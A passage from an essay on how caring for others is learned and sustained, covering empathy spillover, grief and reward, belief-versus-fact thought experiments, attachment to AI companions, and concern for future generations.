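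Millidge's view predicts more empathy for those who resemble us, and he reports that people empathise more with their own group and with species more closely related to humans. He also cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. These findings fit his view, but an evolved drive to care for kin and companions would produce much the same pattern.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that people routinely learn to tell similar things apart. Tofu and feta look alike and people eat both with a fork, but once someone has tasted feta, liking tofu no longer makes them like feta. Eating tofu and watching someone else eat it differ even more, since only eating it fills one's own stomach. If watching leads the brain to predict the reward of eating, that prediction is false, and learning removes it.

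The rule from the previous section can be applied to a small child who loves hugs and at first attaches the whole value, 1, to the feature "hug". The child then alternately sees another child hugged, which brings no reward, and gets a hug, which brings a reward of 1. Each hug the child gets has two features, "hug" and "me", and the value gradually moves from the first to the second. After 10 hugs of each kind, somebody else's hug is still worth about 0.52 to the child, and after 50 it is worth 0.10. The learning therefore ends where Byrnes says it does, but it takes longer than he suggests when he says the spillover would not last five minutes. A child who sees and gets several hugs a day would take a couple of weeks.

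Byrnes concedes that a baby may briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. He also accepts that the concepts still overlap after the motivation has gone, and thinks an evolved mechanism may use the overlap, as in his own account.

Byrnes had already raised the objection with Millidge in the comments on the 2023 essay, using chocolate as the example. Millidge answered that empathy often does wear off in this way, and that people become desensitised to things they see repeatedly. Where it lasts, he suggested, the brain has some mechanism that uses the spillover to produce real reward, positive for friends and negative for enemies, which is close to Byrnes's circuit. They still disagree about how much learning produces on its own, but both explain lasting care by something besides spillover.

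One of Byrnes's readers proposed that no special mechanism is needed, because being nice to people is rewarded in almost every environment, and a habit that keeps being rewarded doesn't fade. Byrnes thinks such kindness would disappear as soon as it stopped being useful. He points out that he didn't drive as a boy, because it was illegal and dangerous, but started without hesitation when he was old enough. The reader's proposal may explain much everyday politeness. It is worse at explaining the man's care for his friend abroad, who doesn't know he is thinking of her, and worse still at explaining care for the dead.

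### Care that arranges its own rewards

Shard theorists look at what an established value leads a person to do. A man who cares about his friend sends her a message on her birthday, saves up for a flight to see her, and tells stories about her to others who liked her. These actions tend to bring reward while he is thinking of her, so his care helps produce the rewards that maintain it. If he cares a little less, he calls less often, gets fewer rewards, and then cares less again. Many friendships seem to lapse this way without anyone deciding to end them.

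This is plausible for friends who can be reached, but reward is still rare. A person who thinks of someone 700 times a year and visits once is rewarded on 1 occasion in 700. To keep the value high, most thoughts must either bring some reward themselves or not count as occasions for learning. Shard theorists can accept either. A value can also influence what a person thinks about, so the man may find himself remembering a holiday with his friend and enjoying it. But if memories are themselves rewarding, shard theorists need to explain why, and Byrnes at least offers an explanation.

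The accounts' predictions would differ most clearly for someone who can neither contact the absent person nor arrange any substitute. If the rewards that sustain care come from the carer's own actions, care should weaken. If an inborn circuit supplies those rewards, care should last as long as the carer still thinks of the absent person as a friend who is doing well. Death comes close to such a case, since no action can bring the dead back.

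### Grief

A widow who arranged her husband's funeral knows that he is dead, but she still listens for his key in the door at six in the evening.

*Grieving as a Form of Learning* (O'Connor and Seeley, 2021) describes grief as a conflict between two kinds of knowledge. A widow remembers a single event, her husband's death, but she also has general knowledge, built up over thousands of evenings when he came home, that he is a permanent part of her life. O'Connor and Seeley call this the "Gone-But-Also-Everlasting" model and suggest that the conflict may explain why grieving takes so long. O'Connor, a psychologist who worked on one of the first brain-imaging studies of grief, also describes the theory in *Grief Is a Learning Experience*, a Scientific American interview that presents adjusting to a death as a kind of rewiring.

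On this view, the widow has two things to learn. Her world model has to stop predicting that her husband will come home, and each evening without him corrects it a little. The value she attaches to his return also has to change, or she has to find other things to want. These changes could happen at different speeds, so she may be quite sure that he won't come back long before she stops wanting him to.

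*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes grief as the extinction of a very strong learned value, and fits this process to the stages proposed by the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross. In denial, the mourner avoids thoughts that acknowledge the loss, so the value survives intact. In anger, heightened arousal goes into defending the value. Despair comes when the value wears away. This account is speculative, and the stages have weak empirical support, but the part about denial is testable. If a value weakens only when a person faces the absence of the reward, a person who avoids facing it should keep the value, however much time passes.

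There is some evidence for this. *Exploring the role of empathy in prolonged grief reactions to bereavement* (2023) notes that persistent avoidance of reminders may prolong grief, and that treating avoidance is a core part of psychotherapy for it. But mourners often don't know what they are avoiding, so researchers can't easily measure it. Avoidance is also only part of the explanation, since people whose grief doesn't ease tend to be preoccupied with the dead person, and all those thoughts ought to lower the value. Some of the thoughts might fail to do so, because O'Connor and colleagues mention that such people report pleasant reveries in which they ignore the death. A reverie of this kind wouldn't teach them that the person is gone, and if Byrnes is right, it might bring reward.

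In *Adapting to Loss* (2025), Dulberg, Dubey and Cohen suggest that the pain of grief may help people unlearn old habits and so find other sources of reward. Their model uses memory replay, in which a learner learns again from stored experiences and can attach new rewards to them. When a widow remembers a dinner with her husband, for example, the memory now brings pain instead of the original pleasure.

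A simple calculation shows what the pain might add. If each replayed memory carries a reward of 0, a value of 1 falls to about 0.48 after 7 memories and never quite reaches 0. If each carries a reward of −1, the value is already slightly below 0 after 7. Painful remembering would therefore end a habit such as setting the table for two sooner. Dulberg and colleagues use simulations to find the best settings for a griever and to account for differences between people's grief over time. The simulations show that grief could serve this purpose, not that it evolved to. The habits it removes are the widow's habits of seeking her husband, and she could lose all of them and still care what he would have wanted.

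### Yearning and the reward system

For a minority of bereaved people, yearning doesn't ease. Clinicians diagnose prolonged grief disorder when symptoms such as persistent yearning and disbelief are still severe and disabling 12 months after the death. *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder* (2021), the plan for a drug trial, estimates that 7 to 10 per cent of bereaved people meet the criteria, while *Desire thinking as a cognitive mechanism of yearning after bereavement* (2026) estimates about 5 per cent.

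*Craving love?* (O'Connor, Wellisch and colleagues, 2008) was an early and influential study of the brain in this condition. The researchers scanned 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer within the past five years. Based on interviews, they classified 11 as having complicated grief, an older name for a very similar condition, and 12 as grieving in the usual way. Each woman provided a photograph of her dead relative and described the death, and the researchers took 15 words from her account. In the scanner, she saw the relative's face or a stranger's, paired with one of these words or a neutral one.

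The researchers looked at the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum most often associated with reward. In the women with complicated grief, it responded more to grief words than to neutral ones. In the others it responded less to grief words, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 23 women, those with a stronger response also reported more yearning (a correlation of 0.42). The time since the death made no detectable difference. Both groups showed activity in regions involved in pain when they saw the photographs and words.

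O'Connor and colleagues relate this to two theories. In one, grief helps a person accept the death and detach. In the other, grief is a protest against separation that drives the mourner to seek reunion. They suggest that each theory may be right about some people, and that those with complicated grief still respond to reminders as if reunion would follow. They compare the reveries to cravings, which people with addictions often find distressing, and don't claim that the reveries are satisfying.

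The evidence is thinner than the paper's title suggests. The main group had only 11 women, the cluster of brain activity was small, and the researchers did not correct the statistical threshold for the number of places in the brain they tested. They also measured the correlation with yearning in a cluster they had chosen because it separated the two groups. Yearning is part of what defines complicated grief, so some correlation was almost bound to appear. When the women saw photographs, activity in the nucleus accumbens differed between the groups only in the first third of the trials, not over the whole session, which the researchers attributed to the women getting used to the same picture. In those early trials the correlation with yearning was 0.36, which with 23 people passes the 5 per cent threshold only in a one-sided test.

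*Desire thinking* reports that several imaging studies since the 2008 study have linked reminders of the dead with reward-related activity, both in bereaved people generally and in those with prolonged grief disorder. This strengthens the connection between grief and reward, but makes the difference the 2008 study found between the groups less clear. A grief researcher told Nautilus that people with prolonged grief mostly seek out the dead person, while people with anxiety or post-traumatic stress avoid reminders, and that reward regions tend to be more disturbed in prolonged grief than in other disorders.

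Other studies point to different regions. Neurocritic's *Is Mourning Rewarding?* (2019), a blog post about the 2008 paper, cites work by McConnell, Killgore and O'Connor in which yearning predicted activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. It also cites research that links the nucleus accumbens to dread as well as desire, so activity there doesn't necessarily mean pleasure. Fernández-Alcántara, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2020), in *Increased Amygdala Activations during the Emotional Experience of Death-Related Pictures*, found a stronger amygdala response in people with complicated grief. *The nature of grief* (2024), a review, traces this research back to a scan of eight recently bereaved women and notes that the regions the scan identified, such as the posterior cingulate cortex, have many other functions.

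Nearly all of these studies measured each person only once, so they can't show whether a value fades. O'Connor points out in a set of slides, *Metrics of Adaptation After Loss*, that her scanning task elicited a moment of grief, whereas many of her questions were about grieving over time. Hwang, Blair and colleagues (2026) write in *Emotion regulation in prolonged grief disorder in later life* that long-term imaging data on bereaved adults are still lacking, and they have planned a study to collect some. The naltrexone trial might test the addiction comparison more directly. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, and doctors use it to treat alcohol and opioid dependence. If yearning for a dead person works like craving, the drug should reduce it.

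### Caring about the dead without craving them

Even if the reward findings held up, they would concern yearning, which is a desire to be with somebody. The widow may want her husband back because she is lonely. Byrnes lists loneliness and love among the drives that probably have separate circuits from compassion. Wanting company is different from wanting someone else to be well, and a scan of the nucleus accumbens doesn't distinguish the two.

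The 12 women with ordinary grief lacked the craving-like response, but they still reacted with pain to pictures of their mothers and sisters, and there is no reason to think they had stopped loving them. So a person can apparently go on caring for the dead after the craving has gone, or without ever having had it as strongly.

Klass, Silverman and Nickman argued in 1996 that grief need not end in detachment, which older theories tended to treat as the goal. According to Info Nexus' *The Psychology of Grief*, their theory of continuing bonds holds that many people adapt well while keeping an inner relationship with the person who died. For example, a son might keep pruning his father's roses because he promised to. He no longer expects his father to walk into the garden, and he may not yearn for him, but he wants the roses to look the way his father liked them.

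Extinction affects these two kinds of attachment differently. The wish for the father's return is never fulfilled, so repeated disappointment can weaken it. The wish to do as he would have liked is fulfilled whenever the son prunes the roses well, and it can last indefinitely if this gives the son some satisfaction. Continuing bonds would then be the attainable part of a person's love, which remains after the unattainable part has faded. This is a conjecture, and the theory of continuing bonds doesn't depend on it.

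Byrnes's circuit could produce the son's satisfaction. As he describes it, the circuit needs only an active idea of a person, a feeling that person seems to have, and a setting that marks the person as a friend. It doesn't check whether the person is alive, so picturing his father's pleasure at the roses could bring the son reward even though he knows his father feels nothing now. On this account, the innate part of the brain has no concept of death, just as Byrnes says it has no concept of a saxophone.

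A shard theorist could tell much of the same story. Thirty years of reward from the father's approval strengthened the son's thoughts about it, and those thoughts now lead him into the garden. But the praise has stopped, so this explanation also needs the thought of the father's pleasure to be rewarding in itself. Lasting care for the dead is therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the reinforcement story, in which a learned value needs continued reward from outside. It favours accounts in which thinking about a person can itself produce reward, of which Byrnes's is the most detailed. It doesn't show that the circuit he proposes exists, because a person whose brain did not update its values during memory and imagination would also keep loving the dead, without any reward.

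## When belief and fact come apart

The son who prunes his father's roses will never learn whether his father would have liked them. His satisfaction comes from picturing his father's pleasure, so one might suspect that he cares only about the picture. One might suspect the same of the man whose friend moved abroad. Each of them can act only on what he believes about someone else, and every account so far places reward inside the carer's own head.

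In ordinary life, beliefs match the facts well enough that people don't have to ask which matters to them. Philosophers and psychologists have therefore looked for cases, mostly invented, in which a person must choose between believing that something they want is true and its actually being true.

### Two buttons

A reader raised such a case in the online discussion of Turner and Pope's argument about dogs. Suppose a woman has to press one of two buttons. The green button makes her dog happy but leaves her believing it is miserable. The red button makes the dog miserable but leaves her believing it is happy. Most dog owners would probably say they'd press green, which seems to show that they care about the dog and not about their belief.

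The reader who described the case doubted that it showed this. When the woman chooses, she has only an estimate of the dog's future. Pressing green shows that she values her present estimate of the dog's happiness over her present estimate of what she will later believe. On this view, everyone who makes a decision is optimising a mental picture of the world as it will be afterwards. The reader wasn't sure whether this differed from caring about real dogs. Someone else replied that it is the same thing, because a creature that relies on a mental picture of the world can only care about the world by using that picture.

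Another choice shows whether the difference matters in practice. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the dog has a sore tooth, which the woman would never notice. The vet can find and treat it, and an examination costs 40 euros. She would pay 500 euros to spare the dog the pain, so an examination is worth about 100 euros to her and she books one. If she valued her present estimate of the dog's comfort, she would also book it, because she now expects the dog to be more comfortable if she goes. If she valued only what she will believe later, she would stay at home, because she would go on believing that the dog was fine and would save the 40 euros.

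Whether she values the dog or her present estimate of the dog, she would make the same decision, here and in any other choice. She has already made the estimate by the time she acts, so she can't improve it by deceiving herself. Self-deception changes only later beliefs, and someone who presses green isn't choosing for the sake of those. So the objection describes how caring works but doesn't predict different behaviour.

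The buttons also leave open what the woman's estimate is about. If "happy" means little more to her than a wagging tail, she might be content with a drug that kept the tail wagging. Pressing green shows that she cares about something besides her own later feelings, but that thing may be much cruder than the dog's welfare.

A learner that predicts its own future reward and picks whatever brings the most would press red, since years of false contentment feel better than years of false worry. Byrnes thinks people work differently. In his replies to readers, he says an idea seems good or bad at the moment a person has it, partly because it contains concepts that have come just before reward in the past. If "the dog is happy" is worth 0.9 to the woman, and the prospect of her own worry is worth −0.4, the thought of pressing green is worth 0.5. She presses green, although she would press red if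 she dreaded worry enough.

Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why someone can understand how pleasurable cocaine is and still not want it. They judge the plan by their present values, which the drug would change only after they took it. One critic thinks this explanation is too delicate. A simple learner might enjoy videos of the thing it wants, a cleverer one would want the thing itself, and an even cleverer one might turn to its own reward circuit. The critic suspects that people stop at the real thing because evolution and culture taught them to. Byrnes answers that a learner who watched a video would get no reward afterwards and so conclude that the video wasn't the real thing. That answer works for a fake that disappoints, but the red button would never disappoint the woman, because she would go on believing that her dog was happy.

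### Choosing for someone who will never know

Experimenters can't build the two buttons, but they can come close. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino asked people to choose on behalf of someone else whose beliefs might not match the truth. A 2023 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, appears to describe the same design. Participants choose for another participant, Alex, who wants two books containing handwritten notes to him from their authors. He can get the books with the original notes or with fakes that neither he nor anyone else can tell from the originals.

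Alex also receives a surprise bonus. Participants state how much of it, up to 50 dollars, they would take away so that he gets the original notes. They answer for a case in which Alex finds out which books he has and for one in which he doesn't. A participant who thinks only Alex's beliefs matter has no reason to spend Alex's money on originals he will never know about.

Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22 per cent treated it as depending only on them, and 29 per cent gave weight to both. So about seven in ten cared to some extent about a fact that Alex would never discover. The result is more informative than answers about imaginary buttons because the choices involved actual books and money. But participants were spending Alex's bonus, not their own, so being principled cost them little. They also knew that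 Alex preferred the originals, and some may simply have been respecting his wishes.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known case of conflict between belief and fact in 1974. He imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or being loved, while they float in a tank and believe it is all real. In his 1989 version, people enter for life and forget having done so, and friendly aliens run the machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. Many philosophers took the thought experiment as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

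Several researchers have since put versions of the offer to ordinary people.

| Researchers | Choice | People asked | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Enter the machine, in a shorter description | not given here | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Take a pill that gives the pleasure | not given here | 53% |
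| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | about 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | about 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Choose for a stranger, with more pleasure in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Rowland (2017) | Choose for a stranger, with equal happiness either way | 81 | 10% |

De Brigard reversed the offer by asking students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and then to choose whether to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13 per cent chose reality, but that figure comes from the version in which they would wake up in a maximum-security prison. When real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to leave. De Brigard concluded that people mainly dislike abandoning the life they know, whether or not it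 is real, a preference psychologists call status quo bias. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) defends the same explanation and adds aversion to risk.

His groups were small, and waking up would also have meant losing everyone the students knew. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides, gives a rough estimate of how much the status quo matters. He changed Nozick's offer in steps, and acceptance rose by about 40 percentage points in total. Removing distracting details added 16 points, asking people to choose for a stranger added 12, and neutralising the status quo added another 12. Status quo bias therefore explains some refusals, but probably less than a third of the shift.

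In the version Weijers designed to remove bias, a stranger called Boris had spent half his life in a machine and enjoyed that half far more. A different problem with this version, which Rowland (2017) pointed out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, is that somebody who values reality, but values a great deal of pleasure more, would still send Boris back to the machine. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

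Rowland didn't let participants answer that the choice made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a serious flaw. He replies that participants explained their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that either life would do. Even so, Boris didn't have to give up anything for reality in this version, so a very slight preference for it would have been enough. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it does little to show how much.

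Hindriks and Douven's findings about a pill support the same conclusion. Someone who takes the pill feels wonderful but still sees their own kitchen and talks to their own sister. More people accept the pill than the machine, which suggests that some of those who refuse the machine object more to losing contact with the world than to artificial pleasure. People are also more used to pills than to tanks with electrodes, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

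Nozick's question is about what is good for the person choosing, so philosophers treat concern for other people as a distraction. In the surveys, some people who refused the machine mentioned their responsibilities to others. Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers judge the offer more consistently than other people, and found that they were only slightly more consistent. One philosopher refused because "Gf would be sad". This is a mistake by Nozick's rules, but it is useful evidence about care, because the machine could have given this philosopher the experience of a contented girlfriend without helping the actual one.

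The later surveys by Weijers also suggest that many people refuse the machine partly because the people they love are outside it. He described a machine that serves one person and fills it with improved versions of their favourite people. Of 140 online participants, 42 per cent accepted. He told another 101 people that all their friends and relatives had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be reached, and 68 per cent accepted the imitations.

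The slides are not a finished paper, and their basic figure of 42 per cent is well above the 16 per cent that Weijers had found among students a few years earlier. Wording and audience clearly affect the answers a lot. Participants who reported feeling depressed were more likely to enter, as were those interested in virtual reality, though Weijers notes that he had not yet corrected for testing many possible predictors.

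### A copy of the blanket

Young children face a version of the same choice when somebody offers to replace a beloved blanket. Under the learning rule, a perfect copy should be worth as much as the original, because it has every feature the child has seen, touched or smelled. Hood and Bloom tested this with children of about four and a half in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008).

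The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes an experiment in which researchers showed children a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy objects. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the replicas. When the researchers offered to copy the object that each child took to bed every night, a quarter of the children refused to let it into the machine, and most of the others wanted the original back. Children were more willing to accept a copy of a favourite toy that they weren't attached to in this way.

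The toy comparison counts against status quo bias as a full explanation, since a child who generally disliked exchanges should have objected to losing the toy as well. It doesn't rule out that children are more sceptical of the machine when a loved object is at stake. A child may doubt that any machine could reproduce a blanket's particular smell and frayed corner.

In a second study, Hood and Bloom told children aged about six and a half that a cup or spoon had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children often valued it more than an identical copy, but they didn't do so for an object whose value came from being made of silver. They had no personal memories of the Queen's cup or spoon, so they seem to have valued its history, which nobody can perceive by looking at it. Hood and Bloom conclude that children become attached to individuals independently of any perceptible property.

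Children seem to treat minds as especially hard to copy. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind*, five- and six-year-olds watched a machine apparently duplicate a live hamster. They thought the copy shared more of the original's physical properties than its memories, and they attributed even fewer of those memories to the copy if the original had a name. Children's world models at that age evidently include something inside the hamster that its body doesn't reveal. Shard theorists can take this as support, because learned value can attach to something once it is in the world model, though the experiments don't show that reward attached the value.

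The experiment also fooled every child who believed in the machine. The children who protected their blankets cared which blanket was real, but they had no way to check. If a parent had secretly replaced a blanket with a good enough replica, the child would presumably have hugged the replica and been content.

### Care where there may be nobody

The blanket has no feelings, and most children would probably admit it if pressed. Chatbots are harder to judge, because they express affection, remember birthdays and ask how somebody's day went. Researchers and philosophers dispute whether any chatbot has feelings. A chatbot's words don't settle the matter, because developers train it on enormous amounts of human writing, and that training would lead it to talk about loneliness and love whether or not it felt anything.

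Luka's app Replika gives each user an AI companion. In February 2023 Luka stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companion had turned cold or had become someone else, and moderators of a Replika forum posted advice on suicide prevention. The next month Luka restored the earlier behaviour for people who had joined before the change.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. Users who thought their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn the old one and value the new one less. In further experiments, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and mourning its loss more than the loss of other products. The comparison with a best friend comes from self-reports by people who had chosen such an app, so it can't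 be extended to people in general.

A larger public dispute followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many people liked for its warmth, with GPT-5. After protests, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Huiqian Lai's 2026 study of 1,482 social media posts from the protest found that some people had built their work around the model and others had come to regard it as a unique companion. In a count of complaints, it is easy to confuse anger at losing a tool with grief at losing a companion.

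The users reacted to the new model much as the children reacted to the copied blanket. GPT-5 was more capable and could also be friendly, but people who had lost GPT-4o wanted that particular model. They were attached to an individual, or to what they took to be one.

This is unsurprising, because the learning rule favours whatever many varied situations have in common. A companion program gives as many varied signs of fondness as a friend does. In the world model of someone who has spent a lifetime among people, the obvious common cause of such signs is a person who is fond of them. Byrnes's proposed circuit would not correct the mistake, if it is one, because it would respond to a convincing chatbot as it responds to the son's picture of his dead father.

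People respond less strongly to something when they know it is not real. In one experiment, 33 people looked at unpleasant and neutral pictures that the researchers described as either real or fictional. When they thought a picture was fictional, they found it less intense and less unpleasant, and their skin and brain responses were weaker. But people still cry at films, and a Replika user who can explain how the program works may still miss it terribly.

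Grief alone therefore doesn't show whether a user yearned for the model or wanted it to be well. Suppose OpenAI had offered GPT-4o's mourners a choice between talking to a perfect imitation while it deleted the model, and keeping the model running somewhere they could never reach it. Users who chose the imitation would be missing the model's company. Users who chose to keep the model running would care about something they believed existed apart from their conversations, and they would be pressing the green button. If the model has no inner life, they would be giving up the comfort of the imitation without benefiting anyone.

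### Buttons without labels

The woman with the dog knows what each button does because the storyteller has told her. Participants in the Alex experiment likewise know which notes are fake. Both cases test what people want when they can see that belief and fact differ. People rarely see this in other situations, and a deception works because the difference is missing from its victim's world model, so the victim can't take it into account when choosing. A woman who would press the green button every time can still be deceived into taking home a drugged dog that wags its tail.

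People could reduce the risk by checking, but they don't check much. Niehaus notes in *Good Intentions* that Americans give about 2 per cent of national income to charity each year, yet only 3 per cent of donors say they have compared how effective different charities are. Some donors may care mainly about feeling generous, like the roughly one fifth of participants who thought that only Alex's beliefs mattered. Others may sincerely want to help. They would reject a charity they knew was useless, but they choose by a photograph of a smiling child because it is the evidence they have and they suppose it is enough.

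Wanting something to be true can also make it harder to find out whether it is. In the essay *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes describes how desires influence beliefs through attention and movement. A person can't simply decide to believe that a sick dog is well, but they can look away from the limp or put off calling the vet. This differs from pressing red because the person never compares the comforting belief with the dog's actual condition. Each act of avoidance seems reasonable by itself, and the avoidance changes what the person believes.

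Byrnes points out that wishful thinking usually harms the person who does it. Someone who kept expecting to find money in an empty wallet would waste the day opening it, and would eventually learn that it was empty. People get much less correction of this kind when they care about distant things. The dog's owner will probably notice in the end that the dog has stopped eating. But a donor may never meet the family their money was meant for, and nobody alive now will find out whether the people of the twenty-fourth century were grateful.

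## Future generations

A forester plants oaks that nobody will fell for 150 years. She sets them close together so they grow straight, and spends several weekends a year thinning them. The people who will use the timber have not been born yet, and she will never learn what they think of it.

The forester's care is harder to explain by reinforcement than any of the cases so far. The son who prunes his father's roses had thirty years of his father's approval, and even Byrnes's account, in which thoughts alone can be rewarding, relies on past meetings to make the thought of a person rewarding. The forester has never met the carpenters of the 2170s or had their approval. She will never see how things turn out for them, so no result can reward or correct her.

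Someone who cares about future generations has no particular people to care about. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a large policy, such as burning all the world's coal, changes who meets whom and when they have children, so that after a century or two no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

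### How far concern reaches

In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked Americans how many future generations matter to them, counting 25 years as a generation. In one study, participants rated their moral concern for the present generation and each of the next 50 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 means the outer fringes of concern. Roughly a fifth of people gave distant generations about as much concern as near ones. Among the rest, the average stayed at 1 or above for seven generations and fell to 0.92 at the eighth.

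The researchers connect this with a principle often attributed to the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, that people should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation. The match is partly a coincidence, because on this scale an average of 0.92 is barely different from 1. Other ways of asking gave limits from about eight to about fifty generations. When participants had only 100 points of concern to divide, they gave more than half to people alive now.

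Feelings also weaken with distance. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno asked people to imagine Mary, who trips while jogging and breaks her ankle, in the present or 25 years from now. People felt less distress for the future Mary, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not rate her pain as significantly lower. The same happened when Mary had trouble breathing. In *The empathy gap that is imperilling future generations*, Coleman reports that empathy fell by 8 to 16 per cent, depending on how far ahead the suffering lay, and that the gap closed when participants first spent 30 seconds picturing Mary's face and the sounds she might make.

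In the breathing study, people who imagined the future Mary felt less distress than those who imagined the present Mary, but agreed more strongly that people born decades from now matter as much as people today (an average of 4.33 out of 7, against 3.81). People's feelings about someone in the future and their beliefs about what they owe that person can therefore move in opposite directions, and may have different origins.

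A person in 2170 is both far away in time and a stranger. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*. They measured how steeply 5,801 students in 12 countries discounted benefits to socially distant people and benefits that came later. Both measures predicted how much the students discounted future generations, but the social one predicted it better. This is a correlation among students, in a working paper, but it suggests that people treat the unborn somewhat as they treat strangers, and that time may not be the main obstacle to caring about them.

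### What people give up

Coleman and DeSteno also asked whether participants would rather treat 3 people for a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the 3) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average was 3.2, so people leaned slightly towards the 3. Someone indifferent between these options counts a person 50 years away as a hundredth of a person today, which is a discount of about 9.6 per cent a year. At that rate, a person 150 years away counts as a millionth. Few people would accept this as a principle. But some participants may have expected a cure by then, which would be a good reason to choose the 3 even if they cared just as much about the 300.

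These patients were hypothetical, but in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues had people play a game for real payoffs. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, from which each may take up to 20. If together they take 50 or less, the pool refills for another group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance of another. Players who hold back gain nothing by it, since only later players benefit and they cannot reciprocate.

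When players decided individually, the pools collapsed even though 68 per cent of players took no more than 10 units, half the maximum. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool. Two pools survived to the third generation and none to the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then had each generation vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools in this version lasted to the end. A selfish player would vote for 20, so voting cannot save the pool unless enough players want to save it.

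A rough calculation shows why the rule made such a difference. Suppose cooperators always take 10, the others take 20, and players are grouped at random. All five players must cooperate under individual choice, but three are enough under median voting.

| Share of players who cooperate | Pool survives under individual choice | Pool survives under median voting |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (observed under individual choice) | 15% | 81% |
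| 88% (observed under voting) | 53% | 99% |

Most of the improvement comes from the rule itself, which stops a minority from emptying the pool. The rest comes from the rise in cooperation from 68 to 88 per cent, which Hauser and colleagues attribute to players who will hold back only if others do. Such players have little reason to take 10 if they expect a neighbour to ruin the pool, so taking 20 doesn't prove that they are indifferent to the next group. A post on the experiment for the Oxford Uehiro Centre leaves to later research whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did.

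The vote worked only if it bound everyone. In another version, a vote among three players bound only those three, and the other two took what they liked. In simulations that used the players' decisions, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations in this version, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound all five.

The game shows that many people will give up half of a possible gain for strangers who can't repay them. But the next "generation" was made up of other living volunteers, and the stakes were small, so the game is better evidence about fairness to strangers than about concern for the unborn. It also shows that a society can fail its successors even if most of its members care about them, so the state of the climate or the forests is a poor measure of how much individuals care.

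### From known children to unknown ones

The forester has a six-year-old granddaughter, and perhaps her concern for the carpenters of the 2170s extends her love for the girl. Under the learning rule used in earlier sections, reward that arrives when a particular child is happy strengthens both the feature "this child" and the feature "a child is happy". The second feature also applies to children nobody has met, including those not yet born.

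The weakness of this route is that the forester also sees many children whose happiness brings her no reward. Each time, "a child is happy" loses value, and more of that value becomes tied to the girl's happiness in particular, just as learning separates the value of one's own hugs from that of other people's. The forester never sees unborn children, but "a child is happy" applies to them as well as to the children next door, so their happiness loses value too. If Byrnes is right that strangers' pleasure can bring some reward by itself, "a child is happy" would keep some value.

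The forester's concern for distant generations might instead come from love of her own family. She cares about her granddaughter, who will one day care about grandchildren of her own. If the forester gives each generation half the weight of the one before, her children count for a half and the seventh generation for less than one per cent. For the seventh generation to count for a half, she would have to give each generation about 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. So family love could produce concern that reaches seven generations, but only if very little is lost from each generation to the next.

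In either version, the forester's care is for children she knows, and unborn people benefit because they resemble or descend from those children. Her care would fade if she became estranged from her family, or if she learned that her line would end with her granddaughter. If care for future people arises this way, people with no children in their lives would also care less about the distant future. Coleman mentions that parents may feel more for future people, but lists this as an unanswered research question.

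### Principles learned in words

On Millidge's account, people acquire many of their values through language. This more easily explains concern for the unborn, because people can learn the sentence "future people matter" without meeting anyone from the future. The Haudenosaunee constitution, which people have passed down in speech and writing, includes concern for future generations.

Law and colleagues' 2025 experiments included a small test of whether people can be taught to care about the more distant future. Some participants imagined picking up the shards of a glass bottle they had dropped on a hiking trail, so that nobody would get hurt. They then read and wrote about three arguments: that future people matter whenever they live, that today's decisions shape their lives, and that people today have a duty to make those lives better. Their moral concern reached about 1,000 years ahead,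 compared with about 250 years for participants who didn't do the exercise.

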